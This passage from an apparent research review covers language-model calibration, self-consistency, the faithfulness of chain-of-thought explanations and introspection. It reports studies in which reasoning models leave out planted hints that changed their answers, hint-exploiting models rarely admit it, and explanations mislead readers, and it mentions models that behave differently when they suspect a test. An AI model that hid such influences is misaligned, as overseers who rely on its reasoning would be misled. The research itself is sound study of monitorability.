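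Some models earned more with experience but did not get better at predicting which tasks they could do. Each trial contained nine contracts, and earlier results stayed in the conversation. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers. Its profits rose because being more selective made better use of its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do. That ability, measured by AUROC, did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made about zero profit. After failing on about half of the tasks, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more often than not.

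Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix faults in real software and asked for a new confidence estimate after every step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

### Hard and easy questions

Whether a model looks overconfident depends partly on the test. Suppose a model always reports 70% confidence, and gets 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right. It is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

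*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in eleven models. Over six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

Subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also designed a test in which only the difficulty varies. They told each model a person's sex and current age, and the model guessed when the person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the actual probabilities from US life tables. The models' stated probabilities rose as the margin widened, but by less than the actual ones did. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, compared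 with an actual 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, compared with an actual 92.0%.

The five reasoning models did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the six others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barkan and colleagues' results, because the tasks are different. A model can work out the odds of a lifespan guess from public facts about mortality, without knowing anything about itself, but it can't use the same method to predict whether its own code will run. Many of the reasoning models were also larger, so reasoning may not explain all of their advantage.

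### Asking the model or sampling it again

A tester can sample several answers from a model and see how often they agree, instead of asking the model how sure it is. A common measure is semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread across different meanings.

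Two studies from 2026 compared the methods and reached opposite conclusions. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters. On the 842 questions where they could compare all their measures, sample agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). But its calibration error was also about twice as high (0.070 against 0.037). Stated confidence looked well calibrated because, after the researchers adjusted it, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like always saying 70% in the worked example.

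In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.937 for Claude and 0.956 for DeepSeek. Agreement between an answer and three more samples was less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.765. All three samples repeated the error on four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

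The difference is probably due in part to the choice of models, since small models often give uninformative confidence figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The number of samples matters too. Ghosh and colleagues took ten per question, while three samples allow only four levels of agreement. Meyer and colleagues' figures are also based on so few errors that they could change considerably in a larger test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions and found no clear winner.

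Stated confidence also depends on how the tester asks. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, confidence given as a percentage correlated at only 0.13 with confidence chosen from five verbal labels. The stronger models in Meyer and colleagues' study were steadier, but rewording the request still moved their stated confidence across an 80% threshold for 4–9% of answers, even though the answers stayed the same.

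Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a limited guide to whether they are right, because a model can repeat the same error. Ding analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each run of a question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the runs, but 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often and was slightly more accurate overall. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options.

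Training may make such errors more common. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 after they were trained as assistants. When the researchers sampled the trained models' confident errors ten more times, 68.4% of them repeated the same invented name.

Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The increase also appeared in an analysis limited to problems that the model got wrong repeatedly in both modes. Reasoning still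 made the models more accurate, but comparing a model's repeated answers was less likely to reveal the mistakes that remained.

Low agreement between samples can also mislead. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model must name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks numbers at random, about three-quarters of its answers are right, but two samples match only 1% of the time.

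A developer could train a model to state a confidence that matches how often its sampled answers agree, which would avoid the need for repeated sampling. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to do this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The planned experiment failed, and only a later change to the method gave a positive result. Even a complete success would only teach the model to report its self-consistency, so it would still state high confidence in a wrong answer if it gave that answer every time.

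### The model or the question?

A model can sort its right answers from its wrong ones just by recognising hard questions. If most models fail on obscure rodeo trivia, low confidence on such questions will usually be justified, but it reflects knowledge about the questions rather than about the model itself.

Sample agreement also partly reflects how hard a problem is for models in general. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models several versions of each mathematics problem and measured how much their answers varied. The variation correlated at 0.53–0.56 with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. The correlation still averaged 0.49 among problems that the tested model had answered correctly. An unstable answer may therefore indicate that other models struggle with the problem, even when the answer is correct.

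Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing two models, A and B, which were the same size but trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model A got right. Each model was slightly more confident on the questions it got right, a difference that general difficulty can't explain.

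Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, developed this idea further with three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer would be right from its activations at the end of the question, before it had answered. They then trained other probes to make the same prediction from another model's activations. If a model's activations contain information about its own success that the other model's activations lack, the first probe should do better.

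On the full test sets, it generally didn't. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Someone who predicted that Llama would succeed exactly when Gemma did would be right on about 80% of the factual questions without knowing anything specific to Llama. Such knowledge could only show up clearly in the remaining 20%.

The researchers therefore tested the same probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probes that read a model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other probe and a perfect score. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit the idea that models recall facts in different ways. In mathematics, these probes had no advantage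 even on questions where the models differed. Success there may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can recognize.

The factual advantage is real but very small. In a follow-up with a fourth, larger model, the published differences imply that probes reading a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.57 on two of the three factual datasets, averaged over layers. Such low figures are partly expected, because the probes were trained on all the questions, and general difficulty is a poor guide when one model succeeds and another fails. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use that information when asked how sure it is.

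*Generalized Correctness Models* suggests that predicting a model's correctness well doesn't require information specific to that model. A single model trained on the records of many others predicted their correctness better than models trained to predict their own. It also did better than much larger models' stated confidence in their own answers. A good sense of which questions are difficult may be enough for a user deciding whether to check an answer. It helps less in choosing which of two models to ask, because that choice matters only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

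## Acting in line with stated reasons

A model's stated confidence is a claim about whether its answer is right, which can be checked against an answer key. Its stated reasons are harder to check because they are claims about what caused the answer, and no answer key lists those causes.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the small model Qwen3-8B. A prompt listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 runs, and the reason stated in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs, about the rate expected if it chose two shows at random.

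A tester can check three different things about such a reason:

- **Does the answer follow from the written reasoning?** If the model wants popular shows and *Phineas and Ferb* was a big hit, the choice makes sense.
- **Does the explanation fit the model's behaviour in new cases?** A reader who believed it would expect the model to pick the show wherever it stood in the list. That prediction fails.
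- **Does the explanation describe what caused the answer?** The show's position mattered most, and the model didn't mention it.

A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a model's answer, so an explanation can fit most new cases and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from cholesterol, but its explanation cites age. If older patients usually have higher cholesterol, a reader who goes by age will predict most of the diagnoses correctly. Only a young patient with high cholesterol, or an old one with low cholesterol, would show that the explanation is false.

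### The argument that tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't reach the cause at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it accurately describes the process that led the model to its answer.
2. That process takes place inside the network.
3. Existing tests give the model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs fit together. They don't examine what happens inside.
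4. Outputs can fit together even when different processes produced them. A network might compute its answer with one set of weights and a plausible explanation with another.

They conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model that passes may not have been asked the question that would reveal an inconsistency. They compare the tester to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before the suspect contradicts himself.

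Nobody knows how faithful any model's explanations are, so researchers can't check a faithfulness test against the truth. Parcalabescu and Frank instead compared the tests with each other. They ran eight tests on 11 open models, now several generations old, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. When Llama-2-7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

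GPT-2, the weakest model, scored 100% on two of the tests and 0% on three others because it hardly ever changed its answer. In one test, which suggests an answer to the model, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness. Another test puts a mistake into the model's written reasoning, so an unchanged answer counts as a sign that the model ignored that reasoning.

These results show that the tests can't all measure the same property, but some of them could still measure faithfulness. The conclusion that none do therefore depends on the claim that comparing outputs gives no insight into the process that produced them.

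### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that compares how much each input token contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They argue that these contributions must be similar if the explanation is faithful, and they consider the measure a step closer to the model's inner workings.

CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The program hides many different combinations of input tokens and measures how much the probability of an output rises or falls when a particular token is present. With φⱼ for the resulting value of token j, its share of the total is

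rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

An explanation has many tokens, so the program computes the shares for each token and averages the results. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and those for the explanation. It is 1 if the proportions are the same and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

Suppose three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.31, because the explanation draws mainly on the third word, which hardly affected the answer.

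The tested models scored low, with averages on the five tasks between −0.37 and 0.35. Versions trained for chat mostly scored higher than the base models, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness. An explanation can depend on the same input words as the answer and still misdescribe their effect, for example by stating that old age lowers the risk of heart disease when the model treats it as raising the risk. CC-SHAP hides parts of the input and records how the output changes, without reading the model's activations. It is therefore more like the tests it is meant to improve on than one would expect from the argument for it.

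### What a changed input reveals

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) defends the use of the word "faithfulness" for tests that change the input. If a tester changes one part of the input and the model's answer shifts, the tester learns that the answer depends on that part in this context, which is a fact about the model's process. The tester can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence.

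They add that looking inside a model is not necessarily more reliable. Researchers developed a method for detecting from a model's activations when it gives an answer it "knows" is untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

In their own test, Siegel and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into a question. They measure how far the model's probabilities shift, using

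½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer x before and after the change. In one example, a text described four horses pulling a carriage, and Llama-2-70B had to judge whether the horses were scrawny. It gave 75% to "maybe" and 24% to "definitely false". When the text said "four joyous horses", the figures changed to 5% and 94%, a shift of 0.70. The model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, so it did mention the word that had changed its answer.

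An older version of the test only counted how often explanations left out a word that had changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation between how much a word shifts the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions that word. To score high, a model must mention words that affect its answer and leave out words that don't.

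Llama-2-70B's explanations left out the decisive word in 24% of cases on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 29% for the pairs of sentences. By the older standard, its explanations of the common-sense answers were therefore more faithful. By correlation they were less faithful, at 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs, because they tended to repeat large parts of the question whether or not those parts mattered.

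A test that changes a factor, such as a word, and checks whether the explanation reports it provides evidence about the model's process, as Siegel and colleagues rightly say. But it measures only one part of faithfulness, because it shows that the word mattered and not how the model used it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that even an illogical explanation could pass if it contained the right word. A test that changes nothing and only compares an explanation with an answer measures self-consistency.

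### Planted hints

A popular version of this method plants a hint in the question. Yanda Chen and colleagues used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with 12 open reasoning models. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. The tester picks a wrong option at random and asks again with a hint that points to it, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes this is the answer.
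3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the tester concludes that the hint influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

According to Young, Chen's team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases where a hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models weren't simply being brief. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

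Young found higher rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more responses as acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed between the studies. A model's acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the details of the test.

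The results in the table depend heavily on the judge. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for typical phrases and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
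| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the professor's opinion fairly rarely by Claude's count, but more often than any other hint according to the phrase search. The phrase search counts any mention of what the professor believes, even if the model then claims to have reached the same answer independently.

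Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, tests that only use hints toward wrong answers could overstate how often models disclose what influences them.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so many may have left out the hint along with the rest of their reasoning.

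### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that planted-hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network performs an enormous number of calculations at once, so a short text can't report every influence on the result, but what it does report may be accurate.

Researchers planted hints in questions given to three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful by the usual standard. They then replaced these chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, the model had used its written reasoning even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

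Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each model repeatedly and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. If n samples reach the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With 16 samples and the professor's hint, it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the model's reasoning was often incomplete rather than unfaithful.

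That evidence is weak. If a model mentions the hint in only 10% of its samples, the chance that at least one in 16 does so is about 81%. A user normally reads one response, and nine times out of ten it would leave out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava point out that more samples barely helped with two other types of hint, which they think is evidence against mere luck. But the same would happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

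Another experiment is more informative. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the question without the hint. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. The effect that passes through the reasoning is

p(plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(plain question, reasoning written without it).

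To measure the direct effect, they kept the original reasoning and added the hint only to the question:

p(hinted question, reasoning written without the hint) − p(plain question, reasoning written without the hint).

The professor's hint influenced the reasoning the models wrote, which then influenced their answers. This indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

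The answer therefore depended on the written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues call this "causal faithfulness" and distinguish it from "explanatory faithfulness", which requires an explanation to reflect how the model reached its decision. The reasoning in this experiment was causally faithful but left out a decisive influence. A reader would attribute the answer to the arguments and not suspect that the professor had influenced it. Anyone who reads a chain of thought to find out whether a model gave in to pressure needs that missing information.

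### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Planted-hint tests also yield fewer cases to examine as models improve, because better models fall for hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that doesn't depend on such mistakes. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property researchers call simulatability.

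*Self-CTRL*, which trains models to match their behaviour to their explanations, uses the same standard. It gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the statement is true, a developer can use it to predict where the model will refuse too much or too little.

Mayne and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. For example, one might describe a man in his forties with normal cholesterol, and the other a man in his fifties whose record is otherwise the same.

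The model under test answers the question for one case and explains its answer. A predictor model sees this case, the answer and the other case, and predicts how the tested model will answer the other case. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation in view. If a is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and b its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(b − a) / (1 − a).

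If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, because the explanation removes 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% also removes 30% of the errors, so it gets the same score. A score of 1 means the explanation makes predictions perfect, and a negative score means it makes them worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results of five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%).

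Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. The researchers estimated that someone who always knew a model's most likely answer would score at best 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while both models' explanations scored only about 35%.

Some explanations misled readers. In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women, the model chose to swerve.

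The principle fits the original answer perfectly, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that it would fail in the new case. There, the model takes the active measure it had said it would avoid. GPT-5.2 answered each version once, so the switch could be partly chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, so chance is a less convincing explanation.

### Whose explanation helps?

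An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. For example, a general remark that older patients have a higher risk of heart disease could improve predictions for almost any model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

The models' own explanations helped the predictors slightly more than other models' explanations did. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for the Gemma 3 family to 4.3 for the GPT-5 family, whose own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations. Across the five families, another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was evidently available to other models. These results do not settle whether the remaining advantage comes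 from a model's access to its own workings.

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in written reasoning. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), they gave three small models questions about short passages and had GPT-5-mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. Including a model's chain of thought raised the share of predictions that exactly matched its answers by 18–24 percentage points. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought raised the share by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers.

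Explanations that the models wrote after answering helped much less, adding only about 3–4 points. A chain of thought often reveals facts about the passage that also matter for other questions. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its chain of thought, the model pointed out that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer.

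The size of the benefit also depends on who reads the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Explanations helped both people and models predict another model's answers to altered versions of the questions. Of the two judge models, the weaker gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and the stronger only about 15, because the stronger one already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. The results also varied with how the questions were altered, so a simulatability score depends partly on the reader and the test cases.

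### Strange behaviour in open-ended tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had set up in advance. They took tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour in them. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

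One prompt contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs to a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led it to assume that the first number was the maximum of the range.

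These experiments can also test the model's own explanations. A predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs, and judges whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. The researchers then check whether the predictor does better when it also sees the model's explanation.

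Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both models to explain themselves, using the investigator's findings as examples. The new explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, and so misled strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that describe a model's activations, but none of them improved the predictions. The tools often picked up both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever showed that the first caused the second. These tools don't yet provide a full test of faithfulness, though Parcalabescu and Frank may be right that such a test has to examine the network.

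Training did help when the models only had to judge whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. After training, they judged this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. In a further comparison between two small models, a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient profile contains only a few features, and the cases in each pair differ in at most two of them. An explanation that names the important features and the direction of their effect will cover many of the possible changes. In a long prompt, almost any detail could matter, including the name of an input to a function, and a plausible explanation can easily miss the details that do.

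The studies also selected different kinds of behaviour. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary decisions, for which common-sense reasons are often correct. That would explain why other models' explanations worked nearly as well as a model's own. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that an observer would not expect, so the obvious reason was more likely to be wrong.

The way predictions were requested may also have contributed. In the study of open-ended behaviour, the proposed edit already points to a possible cause. A predictor who reads "rename max and min" can infer that the names may have been misleading, so an explanation adds less. The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason, since Mayne and colleagues found gains for every Qwen 3 model they tested.

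Neither study covers the cases where explanations would be most valuable. Anyone who can run a model can change a patient's age or rename a function's inputs and see whether the output changes. It is much harder to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, since no simple edit to the prompt would remove that suspicion and nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues regard the failure of the three activation tools as a bad sign for such cases, where a user would have no experiment to check a tool's output against.

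## Whether a correct self-report shows inside access

Suppose a developer pastes Llama's test results into a conversation and asks Llama how often it gives in on biology questions. If Llama reads off the right figure, it has self-knowledge but no privileged access, because any other model could read the same results and give the same figure.

Whether a model has inside access to itself matters for oversight. Song and colleagues point out that if a model learns about itself only by methods open to everyone, asking it is in practice the same as asking an external evaluator.

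### The argument from peer comparisons

Researchers often infer privileged access from a comparison with another model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model predicts its own behaviour more accurately than a peer does.
2. The peer has the same information about that behaviour.
3. The peer is equally good at using the information.
4. The model must therefore have a source of information about itself that the peer lacks.

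The self-advantage was clear in Binder and colleagues' trained models, but small or absent in the studies by Ashuach and colleagues and by Mayne and colleagues.

Many studies don't include a peer with the same information. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reviews tests of whether models can report on their internal states, mentions only one test with a truly independent observer of the model's visible output, and that test concerned the sampling temperature.

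It is even harder to make sure the peer can use the information as well as the target can. A more capable model may still predict a target badly because it learned from different text or represents words differently. The target would then have an advantage in predicting itself even without inside access.

### Similar models predict each other

Song, Hu and Mahowald tested this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

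Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Researchers can calculate this without asking the model anything. For the second measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated how strongly its answers favoured the first sentence.

If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But every model is more similar to itself than to any other, so some advantage would appear even without such access. The researchers therefore included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They also measured how similar any two models were by correlating their direct preferences.

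Let r(A, B) be the correlation between model A's answers and model B's probabilities, and s(A, B) the similarity of the two models. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

r(A, B) = a + b · s(A, B) + c · same(A, B),

where "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make c positive. The researchers found that b was positive, so models did match similar models better, but c was, if anything, negative. A second experiment, in which models chose between two continuations of a text, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no answer is correct and models have less reason to agree.

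There may have been little for these experiments to detect. In the grammar test, the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models mostly answered correctly, so they understood the questions, but their answers were apparently based on something other than the probabilities they assign to sentences.

The equation also has a weakness, because a model's similarity to itself is exactly 1 and the equation has to extrapolate to that value from less similar pairs. If the benefit of similarity levels off near 1, a straight line would overestimate the benefit for same-model pairs and could hide a real advantage. The comparison with the near-identical versions of OLMo 2 avoids this problem and also found no advantage, but it covers only models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might do better.

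Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage in self-prediction because they trained their models for the task and didn't control for how similar the models were. Song and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with similar models, so they offer a possible explanation but don't refute the finding. A better test would train two near-identical models on the same record of answers from one of them, then check whether the other predicts those answers equally well.

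Lindsey believes that models predict themselves well because they have access to their own learned abstractions. If so, similarity doesn't compete with privileged access as an explanation, because a near-identical model predicts the target well by having learned nearly the same abstractions. But access shared with a near-identical model is hardly privileged, so the dispute depends partly on whether such a model counts as an outside observer. Someone can predict an identical twin's choices by asking "What would I do?" without looking into the twin's mind. If the twin predicts their own choices by asking the same question, it isn't obvious that they have looked into their own mind either.

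### Reading one's own temperature

Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. They follow philosophers who think people learn about their own minds in much the same way as about other people's, for example by interpreting their own behaviour.

Comşa and Shanahan apply the definition to two self-reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process in six steps. In the last step, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. The description doesn't count as introspection because nothing suggests that the model's internal states caused it.

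In the second case, Comşa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model correctly answered that the setting was low and gave as its reason that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the responses and the responses led to the report.

Song and colleagues tested whether such reports follow the temperature. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judge their own temperature. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

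They also gave the prompts and sentences to other models. The model that wrote a sentence judged the temperature no more accurately than the others, and none beat chance.

These results show that models' reports about their temperature are unreliable, but they are a weak test of inside access. The program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can only infer the setting from the text that comes back to it. A model could have excellent access to its own activations and still fail this test. The results also don't separate the two definitions well, because Comşa and Shanahan require an accurate report, and reports no better than chance don't show introspection by their standard either.

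### Cues in the input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which they take to mean that cues in the input can't explain the report. The other is second-order computation, which means the model must represent its own state, as in "my answer was a guess", and not merely use it.

They begin with an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who asked models to predict labels derived from their own activations. The sentences to be labelled described actions, some of them wrong, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The experimenters found a direction in a model's activations that separated wrong actions from acceptable ones, and sorted the sentences into two groups by how far their activations lay along it. Ji-An and colleagues then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label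 new sentences. The model's success seemed to show that it could monitor its activations.

But a model could also label the sentences just by judging whether the action was wrong. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before they computed the direction. The new direction was still a definite property of the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, the labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. Simple classifiers did at least as well as the model, although their only input was the word vectors from before the network processes them in context.

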